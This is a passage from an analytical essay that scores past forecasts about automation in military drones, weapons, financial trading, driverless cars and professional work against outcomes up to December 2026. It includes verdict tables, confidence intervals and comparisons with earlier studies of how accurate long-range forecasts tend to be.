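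The law explains part of the difference between fields. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can still demand that a human review the decision.

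The rule's scope depends on the word "solely". A bank might argue that its clerk makes the decision, even if the clerk always follows the computer's score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

American law instead mostly gives people a right to know the reasons for a decision. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons, whether or not a person was involved. California is stricter about medicine. Since January 2025, a health insurer there has needed a doctor or other qualified professional to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary.

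None of these rules should have surprised the forecasters. A 1995 EU directive already contained an early version of Article 22, and Khosla himself had named the doctors' lobby as an obstacle.

### Jobs and verdicts

American payrolls grew from about 139 million people in August 2014, when Pew published its results, to more than 158 million at the end of 2025. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The number of doctors rose from roughly 690,000 in 2012 to 840,000 in the mid-2020s.

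Total employment doesn't show the effect of AI alone, because population growth and the recovery from the 2008 crisis also added jobs. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This averages about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million total layoffs in a normal month. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend.

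| Forecast | What it was about | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, 2012: software gives far better medical opinions than the average doctor within 10 to 15 years | Ability | AI diagnosed simulated patients much more accurately than doctors | Correct |
| Khosla, slides: medicine only "20% doctor" by 2030 | Who decides | Doctors still made nearly all medical decisions | Not yet due |
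| IBM, 2011 to 2015: Watson transforms cancer care | Ability | Hospitals dropped it and IBM sold the business | Too vague to score |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs at high risk | Ability | Nobody can check which jobs are automatable | Too vague to score |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: creative and social work safe for a decade or two | Ability | AI could do much of this work in text, images and code | Wrong, too slow |
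| Pew's majority, 2014: no net loss of jobs to AI by 2025 | Employment | Employment grew and few layoffs were due to AI | Correct |
| Pew's minority, 2014: a net loss by 2025 | Employment | The same | Wrong, too fast |
| Autor, 2015: most tasks will not soon be automated | Who does the work | People still did most tasks | Correct |

The verdict on creative and social work is the most debatable. Frey and Osborne said they were judging what technology could do, and on that measure they were too cautious. But most writers and designers still had jobs, so a reader who counts only whole occupations could wait until 2033 to judge the forecast.

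Pew's minority may have been right about the direction but too early. In August 2025 economists at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Layoff counts don't capture this kind of change, because a company that stops hiring juniors does not have to dismiss anyone.

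## How the whole sample scored

Across the eight fields, 76 forecasts now have a verdict. For eight the verdict is "not yet due" and for eleven it is "too vague to score", which leaves 57 with a known outcome. These 57 come from about thirty people and documents. Of these forecasts, 22 were correct (39%), 16 partly right, 5 late and 14 wrong.

In the table, a "planner" is a military or government body, or an official speaking for one. A "seller" is a company or investor that stood to profit from the technology. An "analyst" is an academic, journalist, research firm or other outsider. The horizon is in years. An error is "fast" if the forecaster expected more change than happened, or expected it sooner.

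| Field | Forecaster, year | Kind | Claim | Horizon | Verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones relay radio | 5 | Late | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones suppress air defences | 5 | Wrong | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones gather signals intelligence | 10 | Correct | – |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones patrol the sea | 10 | Late | Fast |
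| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones strike defended targets | 10 | Wrong | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones refuel aircraft | 15 | Partly right | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones do surveillance and battle management | 20 | Partly right | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones fight other aircraft | 20 | Partly right | Fast |
| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Drones carry cargo | 25 | Not yet due | – |
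| Vehicles | Pentagon, 2005 | Planner | Aircraft climb ten levels of autonomy | 20 | Too vague | – |
| Vehicles | Hoffman, 2005 | Planner | Removing the pilot saves little for now | None | Correct | – |
| Vehicles | Jumper, 2005 | Planner | Long-range strike suits drones | None | Too vague | – |
| Vehicles | Project Alpha, via Kurzweil, 2005 | Planner | US force largely robotic | 20 | Wrong | Fast |
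| Vehicles | Pentagon, via New York Times, 2005 | Planner | Robots a major fighting force | Under 10 | Wrong | Fast |
| Vehicles | Sceptics in the same article, 2005 | Planner | Robot soldiers 30 or more years away | 30 | Not yet due | – |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Combat decisions in microseconds | 38 | Not yet due | – |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Modular medium drone | 11 | Wrong | Fast |
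| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Large multi-purpose drone | 11 | Wrong | Fast |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | One pilot flies up to four drones | 1 | Partly right | Fast |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Up to 40% fewer operators | 1 | Wrong | Fast |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Swarms under one operator | 16–38 | Not yet due | – |
| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Loyal wingmen | 11 | Partly right | Fast |
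| Combat | US Air Force, 2009 | Planner | Small drones a cheap threat | None | Correct | – |
| Combat | Singer, 2009 | Analyst | Human control shrinks to a veto | None | Partly right | Fast |
| Combat | Defense Science Board, 2012 | Planner | Armed forces use too little autonomy | None | Too vague | – |
| Combat | Mindell, 2015 | Analyst | People stay closely involved | None | Correct | – |
| Weapons | Sharkey, 2008 | Campaigner | Machines might soon decide to kill | None | Too vague | – |
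| Weapons | Sharkey, 2008 | Campaigner | Deployment comes piecemeal | None | Correct | – |
| Weapons | Sharkey, 2009 | Campaigner | Telling friend from foe takes 50 years | 50 | Not yet due | – |
| Weapons | Pike, 2009 | Analyst | Army fields superhuman armed robots | 10 | Wrong | Fast |
| Weapons | Anderson, 2009 | Analyst | No such robots within a decade | 10 | Correct | – |
| Weapons | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Planner | People needed until AI arrives | 5–15 | Partly right | Slow |
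| Weapons | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Planner | AI arrives | 5–15 | Too vague | – |
| Weapons | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Planner | Machines recognise difficult objects | 9 | Correct | – |
| Weapons | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Campaigner | Fully autonomous weapons possible | 20–30 | Correct | – |
| Weapons | Lord Astor, 2013 | Planner | Not for many years, if at all | None | Too vague | – |
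| Weapons | Open letter, 2015 | Campaigner | Feasible in "years, not decades" | None | Correct | – |
| Governments | Open letter, 2015 | Campaigner | Arms race | None | Correct | – |
| Governments | Open letter, 2015 | Campaigner | Weapons cheap and ubiquitous | None | Partly right | Fast |
| Governments | Open letter, 2015 | Campaigner | Spread to terrorists and warlords | None | Partly right | Fast |
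| Governments | Anderson and Waxman, 2012 | Analyst | Autonomy comes in small steps | None | Correct | – |
| Governments | Anderson and Waxman, 2012 | Analyst | Jamming leads engineers to cut the link | None | Correct | – |
| Governments | Anderson and Waxman, 2012 | Analyst | Treaty ban gains little traction | None | Correct | – |
| Governments | Anderson and Waxman, 2012 | Analyst | Norms grow gradually | None | Partly right | Fast |
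| Governments | Arkin, 2009 | Analyst | Robots obey the law better than soldiers | None | Too vague | – |
| Traders | IBM, 2006 | Seller | Nine in ten traders gone | 9 | Partly right | Fast |
| Traders | Cliff, 2011 | Analyst | Trader numbers could fall dramatically | 10 | Too vague | – |
| Traders | Cliff, 2011 | Analyst | Trader numbers likely to fall | None | Correct | – |
| Markets | Aite Group, 2006 | Analyst | Algorithms do half of US share trading | 4 | Correct | – |
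| Markets | Goldman Sachs, 2006 | Seller | Algorithms do 60% in London | 1 | Late | Fast |
| Markets | US regulator and Boston Consulting Group, by 2011 | Analyst | High-frequency trading above 70% | 4 | Wrong | Fast |
| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | Strategies designed in the cloud | 9–11 | Correct | – |
| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | Custom chips beside exchanges | 9–11 | Correct | – |
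| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | Software-defined silicon | 9–11 | Wrong | Fast |
| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | Computers design the algorithms | 9–11 | Partly right | Fast |
| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | Lower barriers to entry | 9–11 | Partly right | Fast |
| Markets | Cliff and colleagues, 2011 | Analyst | London's position under threat | 9 | Too vague | – |
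| Markets | Haldane, 2011 | Analyst | Trading speeds reach nanoseconds | None | Correct | – |
| Markets | Leinweber and Foresight, 2011–12 | Analyst | More flash crashes | None | Correct | – |
| Markets | Wallach and Allen, 2009 | Analyst | A computer causes a catastrophe | A few | Late | Fast |
| Cars | Brin, 2012 | Seller | Public can ride in driverless cars | 5 | Late | Fast |
| Cars | Nissan, 2013 | Seller | Several self-driving models | 7 | Partly right | Fast |
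| Cars | Urmson, 2015 | Seller | Google's car on sale | 4 | Wrong | Fast |
| Cars | Musk, 2015 | Seller | Complete autonomy | 2 | Partly right | Fast |
| Cars | IEEE, 2012 | Analyst | Up to 75% of cars driverless | 28 | Not yet due | – |
| Cars | Shladover, 2015 | Analyst | Drivers can sleep on some highways | 5–10 | Partly right | Fast |
| Cars | Shladover, 2015 | Analyst | Automated taxis many decades away | Decades | Wrong | Slow |
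| Cars | Shladover, 2015 | Analyst | Driving everywhere many decades away | Decades | Not yet due | – |
| Professions | Khosla, 2012 | Seller | Software's medical opinions beat doctors' | 10–15 | Correct | – |
| Professions | Khosla, slides | Seller | Medicine only "20% doctor" | To 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Professions | IBM, 2011–15 | Seller | Watson transforms cancer care | None | Too vague | – |
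| Professions | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Analyst | 47% of jobs at high risk | 10–20 | Too vague | – |
| Professions | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Analyst | Creative and social work safe | 10–20 | Wrong | Slow |
| Professions | Pew's majority, 2014 | Analyst | No net loss of jobs | 11 | Correct | – |
| Professions | Pew's minority, 2014 | Analyst | Net loss of jobs | 11 | Wrong | Fast |
| Professions | Autor, 2015 | Analyst | Most tasks not soon automated | None | Correct | – |

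The only new verdict is that the forecast that high-frequency trading would pass 70% is wrong, because the American share had stopped growing. The table omits the Pentagon's 2005 forecasts of computer speed and price because they are not about who makes decisions. Dropping the three forecasts about cloud computing and chips in finance for the same reason would only lower the correct share from 39% to 37%.

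Of the 35 forecasts that were not fully correct, 32 erred on the fast side.

### Counts by field, horizon and forecaster

| Field | Correct | Late | Partly right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Combat | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Weapons | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Governments | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Traders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Markets | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
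| Cars | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Professions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the three fields that mostly concern moving machines (vehicles, combat and cars), 4 of 25 forecasts were correct, compared with 9 of 18 in trading, markets and professional work.

| Horizon | Correct | Late | Partly right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 to 11 years | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
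| 12 years or more | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| No firm date | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 17 |

Short-range forecasts did no better than long-range ones, but forecasts with a firm date did much worse than those without one. Of the 40 dated forecasts, 9 were correct (23%), compared with 13 of the 17 undated ones (76%).

Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. An undated forecast has until December 2026 to come true, so it can't be scored as late. But even if the five late forecasts counted as correct, the dated group would reach only 35%.

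| Forecaster | Correct | Late | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Correct, firm dates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 2 of 17 |
| Sellers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Campaigners | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Analysts | 13 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 5 of 15 |

Campaigners seem to have done best, but five of their six forecasts had no firm date. Among forecasts with dates, analysts still did better than planners, though many of the planners' misses come from two documents, the Pentagon's 2005 roadmap and the Air Force's 2009 plan.

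### A strict and a lenient recount

Fourteen verdicts change if a reader is stricter or more lenient about what each forecaster meant, or about how much evidence is enough.

| Forecast | Verdict | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones patrol the sea | Late | Late | Correct |
| Drones do surveillance and battle management | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Drones fight other aircraft | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
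| Robots a major fighting force | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Arms race | Correct | Partly right | Correct |
| Spread to terrorists and warlords | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Algorithms do 60% in London | Late | Late | Correct |
| A computer causes a catastrophe | Late | Wrong | Correct |
| Public can ride in driverless cars | Late | Late | Correct |
| Nissan's self-driving models | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
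| Musk's complete autonomy | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Automated taxis many decades away | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Software's medical opinions beat doctors' | Correct | Partly right | Correct |
| Creative and social work safe | Wrong | Wrong | Not yet due |

Under the strict reading, 20 of 57 forecasts were correct (35%), and under the lenient reading, 26 of 56 were (46%). For example, Brin's forecast becomes correct if it is judged by the ten-year version that one reporter recorded. Wallach and Allen's becomes correct if the 2010 flash crash counts as a catastrophe, and wrong if neither the flash crash nor the Boeing crashes count.

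The definition of an autonomous weapon affects the total more than any of these judgements. If weapons that home in on a signal count as autonomous, four of the correct forecasts about weapons become wrong, and the strict total falls to 16 out of 57, or 28%.

### How little 57 forecasts can prove

Suppose that forecasts of this kind come true at some underlying rate *r*. A sample of *n* forecasts with *k* correct is compatible with every *r* for which

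|*k*/*n* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

The number 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For 22 correct out of 57, *r* could be anywhere from 27% to 52%.

Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 57 forecasts as independent. For example, more than one forecast in the same roadmap failed because the Pentagon ended its combat drone programme in 2006. If forecasts from the same source tend to succeed or fail together, the sample holds about as much information as 30 independent forecasts. Twelve correct out of 30 is almost the same share as in the full sample, and it is compatible with a true rate of roughly 25% to 58%.

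The results for the smaller groups are even less certain. None of the six forecasts about cars was correct, but the true rate could still be as high as 39%, the same as the whole sample's. Only the gap between dated and undated forecasts is large enough to be fairly sure of, because the ranges for their true rates, 12% to 38% and 53% to 90%, don't overlap. These ranges don't account for the sample's bias towards famous forecasts.

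### What larger studies found

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported the highest success rate, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 (a few about 2025) from five sets of writings from 1991 to 2000, including a novel. They dropped vague statements and removed caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the statements from 0 to 1, and at least four scored each one. A statement counted as entirely true if a fully tested system existed anywhere in the world, or if somebody was selling one or using one experimentally.

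The average score was 76%. Kott and Perconti also found that 81% of the statements were at least half true and 89% pointed to research that was still promising. Their later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Both men had led research at the Army's laboratory, so they had some incentive to show that long-range forecasts are useful.

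The 38 statements about sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 87%, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 65%. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in 200 studies. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap in a hundred forecasts from 1967. Judges considered fewer than half of the hundred good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

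Of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, 33 (41%) came partly or wholly from a book that Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution published in 2000. O'Hanlon (2018) graded the book himself in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He had predicted moderate, high or revolutionary progress in 29 technologies, and he left 19 of those ratings (66%) unchanged. He revised all eight of his "high" ratings, lowering seven and raising robotics to revolutionary.

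By O'Hanlon's own revised ratings, he got 19 of his 29 forecasts right, and would have got 24 right by forecasting "moderate" every time. He still concluded that his caution had been broadly right.

The largest study is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which the research company Bryce Space and Technology carried out for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its analysts extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, on subjects from population to spaceflight, and could verify the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded, and the rate for technology forecasts was 37%.

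Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. The funder's review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, calls the comparison with random guessing unconvincing. The success rate barely changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked. By contrast, an earlier study by some of the same analysts, Fye and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), found a rate of 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead but only 14% beyond that, according to Kott and Perconti.

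Two more projects scored individual futurists. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009 from a book Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. One group's assessments came out 42% true or weakly true, and another's 30%. A second round covered Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and only 24% were true or weakly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

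*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) discusses predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made outside their fiction, mostly at least 30 years ahead. The research firm Arb scored the predictions for Karnofsky. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions Arb considered difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein 6%, or one out of 17. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and wanted people to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, which may be why he found these results "fine".

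| Study | Forecasts | Who judged | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample above | 57 | One assessor | It happened by its date | 39% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Army scientists | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 29 | The forecaster | The right one of three ratings | 66% |
| Mullins | 435 | Company analysts | It happened close to its date | 35% |
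| Armstrong, for 2009 | 172 | Volunteers | True or weakly true | 30% to 42% |
| Karnofsky, three writers together | 389 | Research firm | It appears correct today | 44% |

### Why the rates differ

The rule about dates probably explains most of the difference between 35% and 76%. If late and partly right forecasts counted as successes, the success rate in the sample above would rise from 39% to 75%, almost the same as Kott and Perconti's figure. Their rule is also lenient about whether a technology is in use. Seven of nine assessors rated the forecast that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts entirely true, although the US Army had no robotic fighting vehicle in regular service. This leniency makes sense for someone choosing what to research, but an officer deciding how many drivers to train needs to know when the vehicles will arrive. Kott (2019) argues in *The Future of War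 Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away.

Mullins's rule would change some verdicts in both directions. The Pentagon's forecast for radio relay, which arrived a year late, would count as correct. Human Rights Watch's forecast would count as wrong, because the weapons appeared about nine years before the earliest date its experts gave. In the sample above, a forecast counts as correct if the event comes early, so many forecasts that were too slow are not recorded as errors. This is probably one reason why 32 of the sample's 35 errors were forecasts that were too fast, whereas Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too slow as too fast.

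Scores also depend on who judges. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct in one self-assessment and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. Both rates are at least twice what either group of volunteers gave him. The volunteers also disagreed with each other, although they scored the same book on the same scale. A second assessor would no doubt change some of the 57 verdicts above.

The studies also differ in the stage at which vague forecasts were removed. Kott and Perconti dropped them before scoring, Mullins could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts, and Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 ambiguous cases. Counting those 69 as failures would lower the three writers' combined rate from 44% to 37%. Counting the eleven vague forecasts in the sample above as failures would lower its rate from 39% to 32%.

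## Which kinds of reasoning succeeded and which failed

Most of the forecasters gave reasons, and those in several fields used the same few kinds of inference. Of the 57 forecasts with a known outcome, 41 relied on at least one of eight such kinds. The other 16 relied on something else, such as the expert estimates that Human Rights Watch cited. Fourteen forecasts relied on more than one kind, so they appear in more than one row.

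| Inference | Correct | Late | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Correct, firm dates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology already used in a niche will spread | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 12 |
| Enough computing power will bring human-level judgement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Automating a task will remove the job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 of 3 |
| A successful demonstration will lead to service | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 of 6 |
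| Competition in speed will force people out | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 2 |
| A programme will keep to its schedule | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Law, budgets and habit will add years | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Change will come gradually | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | None dated |

The last column matters because forecasts without firm dates did far better throughout the sample.

### Extending a technology that already works

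People who already rely on a machine for one job will probably soon use it for more of that job or for a similar one. The Pentagon's planners reasoned this way about radio relay, signals intelligence and maritime patrol, which they expected to give to Global Hawk or something like it. For signals intelligence, they proposed in *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) that the mission crews of aircraft such as Rivet Joint do the same work from vans on the ground, an arrangement the Air Force already used with the U-2.

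In 2009 the Air Force's planners extended existing practice when they forecast small exploding drones, one pilot for up to four drones, and fewer operators. In finance, Aite Group, Goldman Sachs and whoever first forecast a 70% share for high-frequency trading extrapolated a growth trend. Dave Cliff and his colleagues looked for technologies that existed but few traders used: cloud computers, custom chips, software-defined silicon and algorithms designed by computers.

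Eight of these 13 forecasts came true in full, three of them late. Among forecasts with firm dates, 7 of the 12 that extended a working technology came true in full by December 2026, compared with 7 of the other 28.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Kott and Perconti cite the explanation that forecasts made in 1967 about computers did so well because computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper.

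The forecast that high-frequency trading would reach 70% of the American market best shows how extrapolating a trend can fail. By some estimates its share was already two-thirds, so 70% looked close. But growth stopped at about that time because too many fast firms were chasing the same profits. Forecasters can't predict such a stop from the trend line alone, so they also have to know what is driving the trend.

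### From processor speed to human judgement

The Pentagon's planners inferred that a computer as fast as a brain could soon do a fighter pilot's thinking, and they based their forecasts for air combat and airlift on this. The Air Force's forecast of combat decisions in microseconds and the forecast of a "largely robotic" force that Ray Kurzweil publicised used the same reasoning. John Pike's forecast of robots with superhuman intellects seems to have used it too. The airlift and microsecond forecasts are not yet due, and none of the other three was correct.

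The long-run claim has held up much better than the dates. According to *Highlights from the UAS Roadmap* (2005), a blogger's summary, the planners thought full autonomy would require human-level intelligence, especially in recognising patterns, and expected the technologies for it between 2015 and 2030. Neural networks matched people at sorting photographs in 2015. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, AI has learned to write most kinds of text and code, diagnose difficult simulated cases better than doctors, and prove major conjectures. Much of this progress came from training larger models on more and faster chips, which would have badly surprised people who dismissed the argument from computing power in 2005.

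The planners had measured the wrong quantity, however. They estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, and left out how much computing it takes to produce one. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A computer with the roadmap's brain speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need:

3 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 95 years

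In practice the work ran on thousands of chips, so a forecaster in 2005 would have had to predict how much companies would spend on training as well as how fast chips would become. The progress also required new algorithms and an enormous amount of text.

*Amara's law*, named after the futurist Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* applies the law to American weapons, using GPS as an example. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft now depends on GPS.

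The sample fits the first half of the law well, since 32 of its 35 mistaken forecasts predicted too much too soon. Only three erred in the other direction, but two of them, Steven Shladover's about taxis and Frey and Osborne's about creative work, did so because they underestimated machine learning.

### From tasks to jobs

IBM inferred from the automation of trading that nine in ten traders would lose their jobs. The Air Force expected to need up to 40% fewer operators once software could fly drones in transit, and a minority of Pew's respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. All three forecasts were wrong. Cliff's more modest forecast that the number of traders was likely to fall was correct.

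The inference can fail in at least three ways. The automated task may be only part of the job, as flying a drone in transit was only part of its crew's work. Lower prices may attract more customers. The machine may also create new work, such as helping driverless taxis that get stuck.

The inference sometimes works. Goldman Sachs's share-trading desk went from 600 traders to two because their job was almost entirely carrying out standard orders. Someone who had listed those traders' daily tasks could have predicted this, but a list of a bond dealer's tasks would have led to a very different prediction.

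### Demonstrations and schedules

Forecasters often infer from a demonstration that a technology will soon be in service. The Pentagon's planners called the combat drones then being tested "just a start" and expected drones to attack air defences and other protected targets within ten years. Sergey Brin, Nissan, Chris Urmson and Elon Musk already had cars that could drive themselves under favourable conditions when they made their forecasts. Only Brin's forecast came true in full, about three years late. It is the best evidence in favour of reasoning from demonstrations, because the cars he showed off led to a public service.

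In a demonstration, engineers can choose the place, the weather and the day. If a vehicle completes 99% of its trips without trouble, a demonstration will almost certainly go well, but a fleet making 70,000 trips a day will have about 700 failures. The Pentagon's planners noted that NASA had flown an unmanned Boeing 720 in the mid-1980s, but four decades later the Air Force's large cargo aircraft still had crews. The planners had already identified "a psychological and a policy barrier", because passengers might refuse to board an aircraft without a crew and foreign governments might refuse to let it land.

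The Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnets instead of explosives, is an example from outside the sample. Its projectiles reached hypersonic speeds in tests, but the barrel wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships had too little electrical power for it. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after about fifteen years and $500 million, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*.

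Programme schedules were almost as unreliable. Ten forecasts relied on them: five from the 2005 roadmap, three from the Air Force's 2009 plan, Nissan's, and the Pentagon's prediction of robot soldiers. Only one was correct. A schedule normally assumes that every stage will go to plan. If a programme has five stages and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%, even if nobody cancels the programme.

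People also have reasons to promise early dates. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* discusses the planning fallacy, which is the habit of estimating from the best case and ignoring how long similar projects took. It also describes managers who exaggerate to win funding, and a military culture that admires people who say something can be done. A RAND study of Future Combat Systems, on which the Army spent at least $19 billion, found that managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. There was similar optimism in 1966, when the Secretary of the Army said of a planned missile defence that "all major engineering problems have been solved". A later version of the system opened at one site in 1975 and closed within months.

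Of the ten forecasts taken from schedules, only the forecast that drones would gather signals intelligence by 2015 was correct. The forecasts that drones would relay radio signals and patrol the sea also came true in full, but late. All three relied on Global Hawk, a drone that was already flying. None of the other seven, which were mostly about new machines, came true in full. Schedules for adding equipment to a machine that already works therefore deserve much more trust than schedules for building a new one.

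### Adding years, and expecting gradual change

Some forecasters allowed extra time for law, budgets and habit. Cliff and his colleagues thought the technology needed five years and doubled that to ten. General Hoffman pointed to the real cost of a pilotless aircraft. Some of Pew's majority expected laws and customs to slow the loss of jobs, and Britain's Ministry of Defence expected legal duties to keep people involved in attacks. Four of these eight forecasts were correct. Among the seven with firm dates, three (43%) were correct, compared with 23% of all dated forecasts, but five of the eight come from Cliff's group.

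The late forecasts give a rough idea of how much time to add. Radio relay took six years instead of five, Brin's public rides took eight instead of five, and maritime patrol took 15 to 18 instead of ten. Doubling the predicted time would have covered all three. It would not have been enough for drones that strike defended targets, which were predicted within ten years and had not entered service after 21.

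The Ministry of Defence's forecast shows that adding time for legal or budgetary obstacles can be a mistake when a country is fighting for survival. Obstacles that hold for decades in peacetime can disappear within months in such a war. Ukraine was losing so many drones to jamming that its army could not wait for software that could apply the law.

Other forecasters, including Noel Sharkey, Anderson and Waxman, P. W. Singer, David Mindell and David Autor, expected change to come in many small steps instead of at one threshold. Five of their seven forecasts were correct, and the other two were partly right. Expecting gradual change gave no visible advantage, though this looks like the best record of all. None of the seven forecasts had a firm date, and eight of the ten other undated forecasts were also correct.

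The idea that automation advances one function at a time still describes very well what engineers did in Ukraine. But it was a poor guide to driverless taxis, because Google gave up on sharing the driving between car and person and went straight to developing a car that needed no driver.

### Why speed removed people from share trading first

Cliff's forecast about traders, the one about custom chips and Andrew Haldane's about nanoseconds all rested on the argument that when rivals compete on speed, people become a handicap and the fastest side removes them. All three were correct, and all concerned financial markets. IBM's forecast and Singer's, that control over weapons would shrink to a veto, were partly right. Air Force planners made the same argument in 2009, writing that aircraft needing little human input would "greatly shorten decision time" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine),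 but people still approved American airstrikes in 2026.

A simple inequality helps to explain the difference. Let *s* be the value of acting at a machine's speed instead of a person's. Let *m* and *h* be the error rates of the machine and the human, *c* the cost of an error, and *b* the share of that cost that falls on whoever decides to use the machine. Using the machine pays if:

*s* > *b* × (*m* − *h*) × *c*

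In the 2015 races to trade shares in London, the average prize was about £2. If a program makes one more mistake per thousand trades than a person would, and each mistake costs £500, the extra mistakes cost an average of 50p a trade. If the firm bears that whole cost, it should use the program. An officer deciding whether to bomb a parked truck has much less reason to use one, because saving two seconds is worth almost nothing and a mistake may kill a family.

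The values of *s*, *b*, *m* and *c* depend heavily on the setting:

| Setting | How digital it is | Errors | Who bears them | Rules | People's role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Orders are electronic messages | Mostly small, and exchanges can cancel extreme trades | Mainly the trading firm | Published and the same for everyone | Out of the loop for each trade, on the loop for the system |
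| Small loans | Applications and payments are data | Lenders can measure them within months | Lenders, and people they wrongly refuse | Largely standard | Out of the loop for most loans |
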